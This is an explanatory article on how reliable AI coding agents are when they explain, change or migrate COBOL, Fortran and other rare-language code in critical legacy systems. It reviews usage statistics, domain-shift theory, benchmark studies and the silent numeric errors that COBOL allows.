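# Reliability of AI Coding Agents on Rare Languages in Critical Legacy Systems

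## Old programming languages, the systems that run on them, and coding agents

COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language) is a programming language for business data processing. A consortium of US government and business organizations began designing it in 1959, and banks, insurers and public agencies still run programs written in it. It is the best known of a group of old languages used in software for payments, tax records, hospital files and industrial machinery. These programs are legacy systems, meaning old software that an organization still depends on and finds hard to change or replace. In the past few years, organizations have started to use AI models to explain, repair and replace these systems.

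A legacy system's age matters less than how hard it is to replace. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls outdated or obsolete systems "legacy". The ten critical legacy systems in GAO's *Information Technology* (2023) ranged from about 8 to 51 years old.

### Where the old languages run

GAO also provides the firmest official evidence of which old systems are still running. For GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), auditors asked 24 agencies to name their three legacy systems most in need of modernization, received 69, and scored them on 16 attributes such as age, vendor support, programming language and security risk. The 11 with the highest scores are between 23 and 60 years old, and eight of them use outdated languages. Both of the Treasury's systems, aged 59 and 51, use COBOL and assembly language, which is one step above a processor's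 own instructions and ties a program to one family of machines. GAO withheld the systems' names as sensitive, and its public summary does not identify the languages of the other six systems with outdated languages. Because agencies nominated their own worst cases, the list cannot show how common such systems are, though GAO thinks there are probably more. A bill that House members introduced in April 2026 would require agencies to inventory all their legacy systems, according to the consultancy CGI (2026).

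Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) collected several organizations' counts of their own code. The Social Security Administration reported roughly 60 million lines of COBOL in 2014. The Bank of New York Mellon said in 2012 that it had 343 million lines in 112,500 programs. But a system's size is a poor guide to its importance. MOCAS, the Pentagon's contract administration system, dates from 1958 and has only about 2 million lines, yet it manages over a trillion dollars. Fortune (2023) reported that the federal government has processed student aid applications since 1973 on a system with about 1 million lines.

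There are fewer public figures on how much the other languages are used, but their uses are better known. PL/I, an IBM language from the 1960s, runs beside COBOL on the mainframes of banks and insurers. RPG runs on IBM's smaller business computers, often in manufacturing and distribution. Fortran is used for numerical work such as weather forecasting and engineering simulation. MUMPS, which combines a language with a database, is used for hospital records, including those of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Ada, which the US Defense Department commissioned, is used in software that controls aircraft and weapons.

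### The famous percentages

Articles about COBOL usually open with the much larger claims that it runs 43% of banking systems, handles 80% of in-person card transactions and 95% of ATM transactions, and carries $3 trillion of commerce a day. These figures are old, and the evidence for them is weak.

An IBM explainer by China and Goodwin (2024) gives a version of all four and credits *PC Magazine*. According to Skinner's *Anyone want to hire an old man who knows COBOL?* (2024), the magazine had cited a 2022 article in a little-known journal. But the percentages were circulating by 2018, when Increment attributed them to companies that sell COBOL maintenance. The $3 trillion figure appears in a Reuters story from April 2017, reprinted as Firstpost's *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset* (2017), which doesn't say who estimated it. China and Goodwin give it as $3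 billion instead of $3 trillion.

The meaning of the 43% figure has changed as sources have repeated it. Skinner applied it to the global financial system, EY (2019) to US banks, and China and Goodwin, rounding it to "more than 40 percent", to online banking systems. These are different claims, since a bank with a single COBOL program would count in full under EY's wording. In August 2026, the software vendor Backbase's blog post *The 57-year-old problem hiding in your core* (2026) still put the share at four in ten and said it had stayed roughly flat for years, as a figure would if nobody measured it again.

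The 95% figure is older still. *Faculty Attitudes toward COBOL and its Place among Other Programming Languages* (Ruby, 2005) cited a source from 2000 for the claim that COBOL on mainframes processed over 95% of "all financial and insurance data", with no mention of cash machines. Cobsolete, a polemical anti-COBOL blog, traces the card and ATM version to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users by Datapro, a research firm that Gartner bought that year. If that is right, the figure describes only mainframe owners who handled card payments, perhaps 19 firms out of 20, though that count is a guess. The blog's account is plausible, but it does not reproduce the survey. An anonymous post on Slashdot's *Are We Overestimating the Number of COBOL Transactions Each Day?* (2021) gives the same account and may come from the same person. The blogger's own replacement figures are no better, since one of them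 takes COBOL's share of all code from the TIOBE index, which ranks languages by search results.

Estimates of how much COBOL exists differ by more than a factor of three. The estimate of 220 billion lines was produced for Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, according to *HackaDay on “The Inevitable Return of COBOL”*, a blog post by COBOLworx, itself a COBOL firm. Micro Focus later commissioned a survey that put the total at 775 to 850 billion. *How much COBOL is really out there?* (Mortimer and Airey, 2024) explains that respondents estimated how much COBOL their organizations had, and the researchers weighted the answers by the respondents' confidence and by Micro Focus's own estimates of market size. Only 40% of respondents were very confident in their answers. The Open Mainframe Project, an industry group, also extrapolated from a survey in 2021 and estimated 250 billion lines, according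 to TechChannel's *Special Report*.

AI researchers repeat these numbers too. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL*, the announcement of an early test of AI models on the language, opens with the 95% and 800 billion figures. None of the global figures deserves much weight. Individual organizations' counts of their own code are enough to show that COBOL runs systems whose failure would matter, but nobody has a sound estimate of its share of the world's banking.

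### Rare in public, common in production

AI models learn to program mostly from code and discussion on the internet. A low-resource language is a programming language with little public code and documentation for models to learn from, regardless of how much private code exists. COBOL qualifies even though a single bank has hundreds of millions of lines of it, because the bank has good reasons to keep that code private. The code contains its business rules and quite possibly security holes. Companies can also find their COBOL embarrassing. Glenn Fleishman, the journalist who wrote the Increment article, told Marketplace that investors would probably get nervous if a company boasted of 10 million lines of COBOL in its annual report.

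Popular languages, by contrast, have plenty of public code. GitHub, the largest host of public code, counted about a billion contributions to public and open-source projects in 2024, and LeadDev noted that Python, JavaScript and TypeScript had the most contributors. Fortran falls in between because scientists publish some of their programs, but researchers who train models still treat it as low-resource. The obvious remedy for the mainframe languages is to find more code. The co-founder of Bloop AI, a startup that sells a COBOL agent, made that case in TechChannel's *Zorse and the Hunt for the Hidden COBOL*.

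### Life on a mainframe

Most business COBOL runs on mainframes, mainly IBM's. These large central computers process great volumes of records with very few interruptions. IBM's *Banking on mainframe-led digital transformation for financial services* reports that Atruvia, which runs technology for more than 800 banks, handles nearly 100 billion transactions a year on eight mainframes.

The work takes two main forms. A batch job is a scheduled program that processes a file of records without a user present. For example, an overnight job might read every savings account, add the day's interest and write a new file for the next job. An online transaction is a request, such as a cash withdrawal, that the system handles at once for a waiting user, while other requests are changing the same database. The two often share data, so a mistake in the overnight batch can cause a customer to see the wrong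 balance at the cash machine in the morning.

A COBOL program's source file contains only part of what determines its behavior. A separate script, written in Job Control Language (JCL), sets the order in which programs run and specifies which files each one reads and writes. The layout of a record is often defined in another shared file, called a copybook, which might assign the first ten characters to an account number and the next eight to a date. Dozens of programs may include the same copybook. If a programmer lengthens one field and overlooks a program that reads those records, that program will look for every later field in the wrong place.

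Old COBOL also lets any part of a program change any of its variables. Increment explained that this makes it very hard to predict what a passage does from that passage alone. Most of the Bank of New York Mellon's 112,500 programs are small modules for routine tasks. The difficulty comes from how they interact and from decades of workarounds that programmers added for a reason.

Few programmers outside these organizations have a mainframe to practice on, and those inside often cannot test with real customer data. A person or an AI tool may therefore have a program's source code but no way to run it in its normal environment.

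That would matter less if the documents were good or the original programmers were still available. According to the Reuters story, the original programmers rarely wrote handbooks, and banks were calling retired specialists back at more than $100 an hour. An Accenture executive noted in the story that some of the missing experts may have died. In a survey by the consultancy Baringa, half of 200 UK banks said they relied on software that only one or two employees at or near retirement age understood, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK banks still run software code written more than 60 years ago*. Baringa advises banks on technology and has an interest in the subject, but the answers came from the banks' own senior managers. GAO also described the supply of people who can support COBOL and assembly language as dwindling, and the research firm Gartner (2026) wrote in June of an "accelerating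 loss of experienced talent" on mainframes.

When COBOL programmers retire, they take with them knowledge of the particular systems they worked on, such as why one bank's loan program treats accounts opened before 1983 differently. A COBOL course does not teach this. There is less reason for alarm about the supply of people who know the language. IBM told Reuters that it had trained more than 180,000 developers in 12 years, and a Micro Focus executive told Increment that outsourcing firms employ large numbers of COBOL programmers, many of them young. A competent programmer can probably learn the language without great trouble.

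### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, writes code, runs commands and revises its work in a loop. The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results.

Suppose a bank wants a new fee in its billing program. The agent first finds and reads the program, its copybooks and its job script. It edits the code and asks the harness to compile it into a form the machine can execute. If the compiler rejects a misspelled variable, the error message goes back to the model, which corrects the line and tries again. Once the program compiles, the agent runs it on test records and revises the code if a bill looks wrong. When it judges the task complete, it stops and writes a summary of what it did.

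Feedback from compiling and running code can make up for much of the training a model lacks. ITPro's *AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training* reports that GPT-5's success rate in Idris, an obscure language, rose from 39% to 96% when University of Southern California researchers showed it its errors and let it retry. Idris is a favorable case, though, because its compiler is unusually strict and rejects many faults that a COBOL compiler would accept. An agent with no mainframe on which to compile and run its work also lacks most of this feedback, and is left to make informed guesses from reading the code.

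Organizations give agents three jobs, and the means of checking differ from one to the next.

Explaining old code is the most cautious use of AI in these systems. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025) reports that Euroclear, which keeps the record of €41 trillion in assets, has tested AI for documenting how its existing programs work before the engineers who know them retire. A wrong explanation doesn't break anything immediately, but a compiler can't catch it either, so the error can go unnoticed until somebody relies on it.

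Changing code means repairing a fault or adding a feature while everything else keeps working. The agent can run tests if the organization has any, but those tests are more likely to cover a new feature, such as a fee, than a forgotten program that reads the same file.

The third job is migration, which means rewriting a program in another language or for another platform while preserving its behavior. COBOL to Java is the usual example. Migration is the largest job, but it has one great advantage: the old program still exists, so engineers can compare its output with the new one's. Thomas (2026) argued in *Lost in Translation* that translating code is different from modernizing a platform, with its databases, security and job schedules. Thomas is an executive at IBM, which makes money from those platforms, but the distinction is still valid.

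### Errors made and errors caught

How far an organization can rely on an agent in any of these jobs depends on two quantities. One is how often the agent makes an error. The other is detectability, the probability that an existing error is caught before it does harm, whether by a compiler, a test, a reviewer or the agent itself. If an agent makes *N* changes, a fraction *p* of them contain an error, and the checks catch a fraction *d* of those, then the expected number of faulty changes that reach live use is

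*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*).

A lower error rate does not necessarily make a system safer, because the number of faulty changes that get through also depends on how many errors the checks catch. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 changes in a popular language and gets 10% of them wrong. The code has good tests, and the checks catch 95% of the errors, so five faulty changes get through. The agent also makes 1,000 changes to an old billing system and gets only 4% wrong. But the tests there are thin and the one reviewer who understood the code has left, so the checks catch half the errors and 20 faulty changes get through.

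Most published tests of AI models measure something close to *p*. Detectability is harder to measure because it depends as much on the organization's test data, staff and access to a working copy of the system as it does on the model. It also varies with the kind of error. A failure to compile is obvious at once, while a program that rounds interest in the wrong direction can run for months unnoticed. The two quantities are also linked. An agent that fixes every error the compiler reports will leave fewer errors in total, but the remaining ones will be harder to find on average.

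## Why models make more errors in languages with little public code

An AI model learns to program from examples, so it does best on code that resembles them. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. All models are subject to some distribution shift, but the shift is large when a model trained mainly on public Python and JavaScript works on a bank's COBOL.

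### Kinds of distribution shift

The simplest kind of distribution shift is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same. This happens when a model trained on short classroom programs is given a 20,000-line payroll program in the same language. In label shift, the mix of right answers changes. For example, most requests in a model's training data may have been for web pages, while a mainframe team mostly needs programs that process files.

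Concept shift is more troublesome, because the same input now requires a different answer. For example, `a[1]` means the second item of a list in Python, where indexing starts at zero, but the first in R, Lua and Julia. *Beyond H-Divergence* (2020), a paper on the theory of learning across domains, treats these changes within one framework and allows them to occur together. They do in a rare programming language, where most of the code looks unfamiliar but some looks familiar and means something else.

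### A limit on the error

The best-known theoretical result on the subject comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They asked how badly a model that learned in one domain, the source, can do in another, the target. Let *h* be a model that sorts inputs into two classes, such as code that compiles and code that doesn't. Let *S*(*h*) be its error rate in the source domain and *T*(*h*) its error rate in the target domain. Then

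*T*(*h*) ≤ *S*(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*.

The term *d* is the divergence between the two domains. Two models of the same type as *h* may disagree more often on inputs from one domain than on inputs from the other. *d* is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate across all pairs of these models, so it lies between 0 and 2. The term *λ* is the error of the best joint model, which is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model of this type can achieve.

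The proof compares *h* with the best joint model, *g*. In the target domain, *h* can be wrong only where *g* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at a rate at most ½*d* higher than in the source domain. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most *S*(*h*) + *S*(*g*). Combining these bounds gives the formula, because *S*(*g*) + *T*(*g*) is *λ*.

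Suppose a model has a 5% error rate in the source domain, the divergence is 0.3, and the best joint model has a combined error of 4%. The target error is then at most 5% + 15% (half the divergence) + 4%, or 24%. It could be much lower, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

Each term corresponds to a different reason for failure. The source error is high when a model is weak at programming in general. The divergence is high when the new code is unlike anything the model has seen, so even a model that programs well may still fail. *λ* is high when the two domains have conflicting rules that no single model can satisfy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, identifies a high *λ* with concept shift. For programming languages, *λ* may well be low, because the text of a program usually reveals its language and one large model can learn separate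 rules for each. The same book points out that making two domains look alike does not supply right answers that the source never contained, a limit no adaptation method can remove. For example, a model cannot infer from public code why one bank treats its older accounts differently.

Nobody can put numbers into this formula for a large language model. The theorem covers models that choose between two classes, while a coding model writes whole programs. Measuring the divergence requires samples from both domains, but AI companies seldom publish their training data and banks don't publish their COBOL. Even with samples, *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) notes that finding the divergence the theory requires is often computationally intractable. Measuring *λ* requires correct answers from the target domain, and researchers usually assume it is small. According to *The Change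 that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022), common methods of adapting a model can make it worse when such assumptions fail.

The size of the models is a further obstacle. When researchers estimate the divergence from *m* samples per domain, Ben-David and colleagues add a term for sampling error:

4√((2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/*δ*)) / *m*).

Here *v* measures the complexity of the type of model, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. To bring this term down to 0.1, *m* would have to be more than 3,000 times *v*. In neural networks, *v* generally grows with the number of parameters, which runs to billions.

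The ceiling on the error rate would probably be useless even if someone could compute it. Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergence by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. COBOL and Python are very easy to tell apart, so the estimate would be close to 2 and the ceiling would be about 100%, yet models get plenty of rare-language code right. The formula is useful for listing what can go wrong, but measuring the error rates requires experiments.

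### Language, dialect and production code

"COBOL is rare in the training data" covers three different shifts, which call for different remedies.

The most obvious reason models make more errors is that the language itself is rare. A model that has seen little COBOL may get its grammar wrong or invent commands that don't exist. Compilers catch many of these errors, and more examples or a good manual can prevent others.

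A model may also have learned the wrong dialect of COBOL. GnuCOBOL is a free compiler that runs on ordinary computers, so students and researchers use it. Banks mostly use IBM's compiler, on mainframes where COBOL programs also contain database queries and commands to CICS, IBM's software for online transactions. An agent with access only to GnuCOBOL can learn from error messages what GnuCOBOL accepts, but IBM's compiler may not accept the same code. There seems to be no good public measurement of how many errors this mismatch causes.

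Finally, the public COBOL that models learn from includes many exercises and small demonstrations, while production programs have grown through decades of patches. A model could know the grammar of IBM's dialect perfectly and still misread those programs.

*Spec2COBOLRot* (2026), which attempts to imitate production code, provides the best evidence on this point. Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher studied 14 real payroll programs from a single system, supplied by the IT services company Sopra Steria. The programs ranged from 360 to 28,387 lines, with a median of 4,660, and relied heavily on copybooks and large shared data structures. The median program had about 96 GO TO statements, which jump to another place in the code, and one had 1,678. Only one program had code that never runs, far fewer than one might expect from old software's reputation.

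The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write new COBOL programs from three specifications, which covered a bank's nightly processing, a monthly payroll and insurance premiums. Once a program compiled under GnuCOBOL and ran, a second agent made it messier. That agent drew on 26 patterns from the real programs, including tangled jumps and unnecessary variables, until the code was close to real programs in size and complexity.

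Two experts with decades of experience in legacy systems reviewed the programs and judged them very clean, arguably too clean for industrial COBOL. The programs had no copybooks, but the researchers had left those out on purpose. The agent closed every IF block with an explicit END-IF, while older programs often rely on a period, which is easier to misplace. It also rarely managed to use REDEFINES, which lets a program read the same stretch of memory under two different layouts. When the target size was large, the model padded programs with near-copies of the same paragraph. Two reviewers and three specifications are a small sample, but the model was capable and had real patterns to copy, and its attempts at messy COBOL were still cleaner than real industrial code.

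The study's second result matters more for maintenance work. The agent was supposed to change each program's structure without changing what it did. Espinasse and colleagues compared the output files before and after in nine runs and found them unchanged in only five. In the other four, the altered program ran but gave different output. The researchers had not made the agent check the output after every round, and they think doing so would have helped.

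### How much worse models do

Joel, Wu and Fard (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation*, reviewed research on rare and specialized languages. They searched four databases, narrowed more than 27,000 publications from 2020 to 2024 down to 111, and added five later ones. They count even Rust, which has 3.5 million developers, as low-resource. They found no standard benchmark for several of these languages, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. The most useful studies test models on the same problems in several languages.

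*Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025) tested six models on 157 short programming problems in six languages. Each model tried every problem 50 times, and a solution counted only if it passed all the tests. The table shows the average success rate across the models and the number of public GitHub projects with at least ten stars, a rough measure of how much serious code is available.

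| Language | Public projects | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 371,000 | 57.3% |
| Java | 135,000 | 47.4% |
| Lua | 16,000 | 43.8% |
| Julia | 6,000 | 36.5% |
| R | 16,000 | 23.1% |
| Racket | 1,000 | 18.7% |

Scarcity explains only part of the difference between languages. Lua and R have equally many projects, but the models did nearly twice as well in Lua. One likely reason is that Lua is more similar to Python. Another is that people use R mostly for statistics, so the R code in a model's training data may be of little help with general programming.

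These models were from 2024 or earlier. A larger study, *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026), tested four newer ones, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on nine languages. The average success rate was 79% in Python and Java, 62% in five low-resource languages, and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit, which are so new that the models had seen almost no code in either. The researchers concluded that low-resource languages may no longer be as hard for models as earlier work had found. However, the gap was wider on difficult problems. On an easy set, o3-mini solved 97% in Python and 80% in Racket, while on a hard set it solved 89% in Python and 52% in Racket. All four models are now well behind the best, so the gap on problems of this size is probably smaller today.

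The kind of error changed along with the number. In Gleam and MoonBit, about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's were grammatical errors, which a compiler would reject at once. In the low-resource languages, grammatical errors typically made up less than 10% of failures, and the rest was valid code that crashed or gave wrong answers. A model's code may thus be harder to check in a language it has partly learned than in one it has barely learned, even though it makes fewer errors. In an R example from the earlier study, a function was supposed to return an empty list when it found no matches, but the model's version returned a null value. The code was grammatical, and a test that always included a match might not have caught the error.

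### How common languages help and mislead

Models do as well as they do in rare languages because programming languages share many concepts. A model that has learned about loops and sorted lists from Python does not have to learn about them again for COBOL.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues (2023) measured how well training on one programming language carries over to others. For most of the study, they trained 58 versions of CodeT5, a small model with 220 million parameters, each on one task in one language. They then tested each version on 11 to 43 languages. On repairing damaged code, models scored 0.98 on average when tested on the language they had trained on and 0.75 when tested on another, while a model with no training on the task scored 0.28. On recognizing whether two programs solve the same problem, the corresponding scores were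 0.91, 0.78 and 0.49.

COBOL gained more than most languages from training in other languages. Its average repair score rose to 0.74 from 0.03, the lowest of the 18 low-resource languages compared. These scores measure how closely the model's text resembles the correct program, not whether the repaired program works. Training in Python helped COBOL repair most, while Haskell, a mathematical language that looks little like COBOL, helped most with recognizing equivalent programs. Fortran did much worse than Haskell on that task, even though it is about as old as COBOL. Baltaji and colleagues had 785,760 Python training examples for that task but only 3,437 in COBOL, too few to train a good COBOL model on their own.

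Knowledge of other languages can also lead models into errors. Cangjie, the programming language of Huawei's HarmonyOS, came out only in 2024, and models have seen little of it. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues tested six models on CangjieBench, a set of 248 Python problems they had translated into Cangjie by hand. Given only a description of each problem, GPT-5 solved 4.8%. Across all six models, more than four-fifths of the failures in this condition came from using other languages' grammar, such as Python-style loops. The models apparently knew how to solve many of the problems but wrote the solutions in a mixture of other languages.

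Giving a model a correct Python solution sometimes lowered its success rate in Cangjie. With a short summary of Cangjie's grammar, GPT-5 solved 64.0% of the function problems from a description alone, but only 44.5% when it also had the correct answer in Python. The share of programs that compiled fell by about as much, from 67.1% to 45.1%, so the example had led the model to revert to Python's grammar. The Python solution did help when GPT-5 ran in an agent harness that let it compile its code and try again, raising the share of all problems solved from 66.9% to 77.0%.

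In a typical migration, the model translates from the rare language into one it handles well, such as from COBOL into Java. If it interprets a COBOL statement by Java's rules, it will write Java that compiles without errors but behaves differently from the original.

### Remedies and their limits

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, is the most direct remedy, but it works unevenly. In their 2025 study, Giagnorio and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 40,000 Racket functions. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, improved from 7.0% to 18.1%, but the largest, with 33 billion, fell from 32.5% to 28.0%. The researchers suspect that the examples were too few to adjust so large a model and mostly damaged what it had already learned. Just putting two worked examples in the request raised the large model's score to 36.2%.

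Ben-David and colleagues also considered a learner that minimizes a weighted mix of errors, with weight *α* on a small target dataset and 1 − *α* on a large source dataset. The mixed error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − *α*)(½*d* + *λ*). Putting more weight on the rare language reduces this difference but makes the result depend on fewer examples. The best balance depends on how much data there is and how far apart the domains are. The balance was probably wrong in the experiments with the large model.

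More training can succeed if there is enough material. Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) gave models further general training on all the public code and documentation they could collect for Gleam and MoonBit, about 28 million and 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) respectively. Because this training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, they applied it to a raw version that had not yet learned to follow them, then added the difference in weights between the published instruction-following version and the original raw one. Success on the hard problems rose from about 1% or less to more than 25%. A bank with hundreds of millions of lines of COBOL has far more material than that, all in its own kind of COBOL. For organizations willing to do it, training on private code is therefore the most promising way to address the difference between public samples and production code.

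When real code is missing, a model can write **synthetic data** for training, but a model with a poor grasp of a language writes poor examples. *Bridge-Coder* found this with languages such as D and had the model draw on its skill in a common language first. In *CodeRise*, Wen, Chen and colleagues started from the formal grammar of very rare languages because examples from existing methods lacked variety. The developers of COBOL-Coder translated Java programs into COBOL. Espinasse and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect such translations to show the habits of old production code, and their own experience with tidy output suggests that the problem is hard to avoid. Synthetic data can teach a model the grammar of COBOL, but it is much less likely to teach it what a program looks like after 40 years of emergency repairs.

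**Manuals and grammar sheets** can supply the missing knowledge in the request, without changing the model. Cheng and colleagues compared giving models a summary of Cangjie's grammar of about 2,100 tokens, relevant pages retrieved from the official manual, or similar code retrieved from some 60,000 public functions and classes. They also ran GPT-5 as an agent that could read the manual and use the compiler. The table shows GPT-5's results from descriptions, as percentages of all 248 problems. The last column is the difference between the other two.

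| What GPT-5 had | Compiled | Passed the tests | Compiled but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.2% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Pages from the manual | 29.8% | 26.2% | 3.6% |
| Similar code | 37.1% | 33.9% | 3.2% |
| Grammar summary | 58.1% | 50.4% | 7.7% |
| Agent with manual and compiler | 80.6% | 66.9% | 13.7% |

A short summary worked better than a search through the full manual, largely because the search often missed the relevant page. The search matched words, so it could miss the page on extracting the start of a string when the request described that task in different words. COBOL has excellent manuals, so grammar errors should be among the easier problems to fix. But those manuals don't cover the details of a particular organization's data, such as what field 14 of a bank's customer record means.

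The last column matters most for legacy systems. Every form of help raised both the success rate and the share of programs that compiled but were wrong. With the agent, that share was more than 30 times higher than with the description alone. On the class problems, more than half of the agent's programs that compiled failed the tests. The agent was still far better than the alternatives, since it solved by far the most problems. But someone who took successful compilation as a sign of correctness would have accepted many bad programs from the agent and few from the unaided model.

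The agent's advantage in this comparison, tool use, also depends on what the tools can reveal. Cheng and colleagues found that at least one of ten separate attempts with the grammar summary passed on 96.3% of the function problems, while a single agent run passed on 84.8% and used about eight times as many tokens. Picking out the right attempt requires good tests, though. *CodeChemist* describes how to create missing tests for a rare language by using a model's ability in a common one. This should suit self-contained functions, but it is harder to see how it would work for a program whose correct behavior depends on one organization's files and rules.

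### Can capable agents work around unfamiliarity?

Most of the results so far come from models weaker than the best current ones. There is good evidence that prior exposure to a language may no longer matter much for a strong agent, because it can read documentation, run experiments and correct itself.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six agents on EsoLang-Bench, a set of problems in languages that hobbyists invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs run in any direction across a grid. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. Each language had 80 ordinary problems, such as sorting numbers, and models solve nearly all of them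 in Python. Each agent could run its code without limit and submit a solution to six hidden tests up to three times.

GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning-effort setting, solved 99.7% of the problems across the four languages, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 only 11.3%. The same six agents all scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test that uses real faults from Python projects. An agent's score in a familiar language is therefore a poor guide to how well it will perform in an unfamiliar one.

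Instead of writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 directly, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the code, a technique known as metaprogramming. On one problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. The generator could name memory cells and reuse code, while anyone writing Brainfuck directly must track every position. With generators prohibited, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as those in Python, except that Opus did somewhat worse with Rust.

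Weaker agents failed even when they knew the technique. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both before and after Sharma and colleagues explained the technique to it in writing. With a small library of working Python helpers, it solved 64. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 4 problems without the library and 7 with it.

This is strong evidence that capable agents can overcome a language's rarity, and agents have improved since. But the test left out most of what makes legacy systems hard. The hobby languages have complete public definitions, and the agents had working interpreters, so they could settle any question about the language by running a few lines of code. An agent with a bank's source code but no mainframe cannot do that. The problems were also short and self-contained, with exact descriptions of the right answer.

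Metaprogramming is of limited use in maintenance because it is a way of writing new code, while maintaining a legacy system usually means understanding and changing existing code. The code it produces is also very hard for people to read. This doesn't matter for the 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which nobody will have to maintain, but a bank's programmers would have to work with the generated COBOL or maintain the generator too.

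The agents could also detect their failures, because the hidden tests reported how many cases a submission had passed. After one such failure, Opus abandoned its handwritten program and built the generator. If the tests had been too limited to expose the fault, Opus would have moved on to the next problem.

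## How COBOL and Fortran code can be wrong without any warning

A silent error is a fault in code that compiles, runs and gives plausible output with no warning. COBOL and Fortran are prone to silent errors because their rules let a program continue in many situations where a newer language would stop it or make the programmer choose what happens.

In COBOL, as in Cangjie, many programs that compile are still wrong. *COBOLAssist* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave several models 146 COBOL tasks and returned the compiler's error messages to them for repair. With GPT-4o, the share of programs that compiled rose from 41.8% to 95.89%, but the share that passed the tests only from 16.4% to 29.45%. After the repairs, about two-thirds of all the programs compiled but were still wrong. Some of these may have crashed or printed obvious nonsense, but COBOL programs can also fail in many ways that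 give no such sign.

### Fields that drop digits

A COBOL programmer fixes the size of every number in advance with a PICTURE (PIC) clause. In `PIC 999V99`, each 9 stands for one digit and the V marks the decimal point, which takes up no storage.

```cobol
01  AMOUNT  PIC 999V99.

MOVE 1234.567 TO AMOUNT        *> AMOUNT is now 234.56
```

According to IBM's *Enterprise COBOL for z/OS 6.3 Language Reference* (2024), the program aligns a number on the decimal point and cuts off any digits that do not fit in the field. Veryant's *Standard Alignment Rules*, written for a different compiler, gives the same rule and specifies truncation "on either end". Losing the last decimal digit is usually harmless, but losing the first digit of $1,234 leaves $234.

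Some COBOL programs rely on losing digits when they move a number into a smaller field. For example, moving the year 2026 into a two-digit field gives 26, a normal way to get a short year. A compiler that rejected every move that loses digits would reject a lot of correct code. IBM's compiler can warn about moves into fields with fewer whole digits, but only if someone turns that option on.

COBOL also has a check for oversized results, called ON SIZE ERROR, which the programmer must add to each calculation. If a result is too large, the check keeps the old value and runs the programmer's error code. Without the check, the program stores the truncated number and continues. The check doesn't work with MOVE, which copies a value from one field to another. A COBOL manual reposted by ManualsOnline suggests adding zero to the amount instead of moving it, because an addition can include the check.

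The same COBOL source code can produce different results under different compiler settings. In one of IBM's examples, moving +12345 into a two-digit binary field leaves +45. But a compiler setting called TRUNC controls whether binary fields lose digits this way, and under one of its values IBM's compiler keeps every digit that physically fits. Organizations often keep such settings in the job script that compiles the program, so an agent that has only the source code can't tell which result the program has been producing.

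Fields can lose a minus sign too. The numbers in this example come from HP's COBOL manual:

```cobol
01  STOCK   PIC 9(5) COMP VALUE 2.
01  ORDERS  PIC 9(5) COMP VALUE 5.

SUBTRACT ORDERS FROM STOCK     *> 3, not -3
SUBTRACT 1 FROM STOCK          *> 2
```

The PICTURE has no S, so the field cannot store a sign. Doing the same calculation in one step from the same starting values, with `COMPUTE STOCK = (STOCK - ORDERS) - 1`, gives 4, because the program drops the sign only when it stores the result. Ordinary Java integers would give −4.

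### Packed decimal

Packed decimal is a mainframe number format that stores two decimal digits per byte, with the sign in the last half-byte. COBOL programmers request it with the word COMP-3. A field declared as `PIC S9(5)V99 COMP-3` holds 12345.67 in four bytes, here in hexadecimal:

```text
12 34 56 7C
```

The C means plus. Micro Focus lists D for minus and F for an unsigned field. The format suits money because it stores decimal amounts exactly, whereas ordinary binary floating point cannot represent $0.10 exactly.

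The four bytes contain no decimal point, so their value depends on the declaration in whichever program reads them:

```cobol
PIC S9(5)V99    COMP-3         *> 12345.67
PIC S9(4)V9(3)  COMP-3         *>  1234.567
PIC S9(7)       COMP-3         *>  1234567
```

An outdated copybook can therefore change every amount in a file by a factor of 10 or 100 while every byte remains valid. IBM's compiler has an optional run-time check, NUMCHECK, that reports fields containing non-numeric data or values too large for their declarations. It would catch a program that reads part of a customer's name as a balance, but all three readings above would pass.

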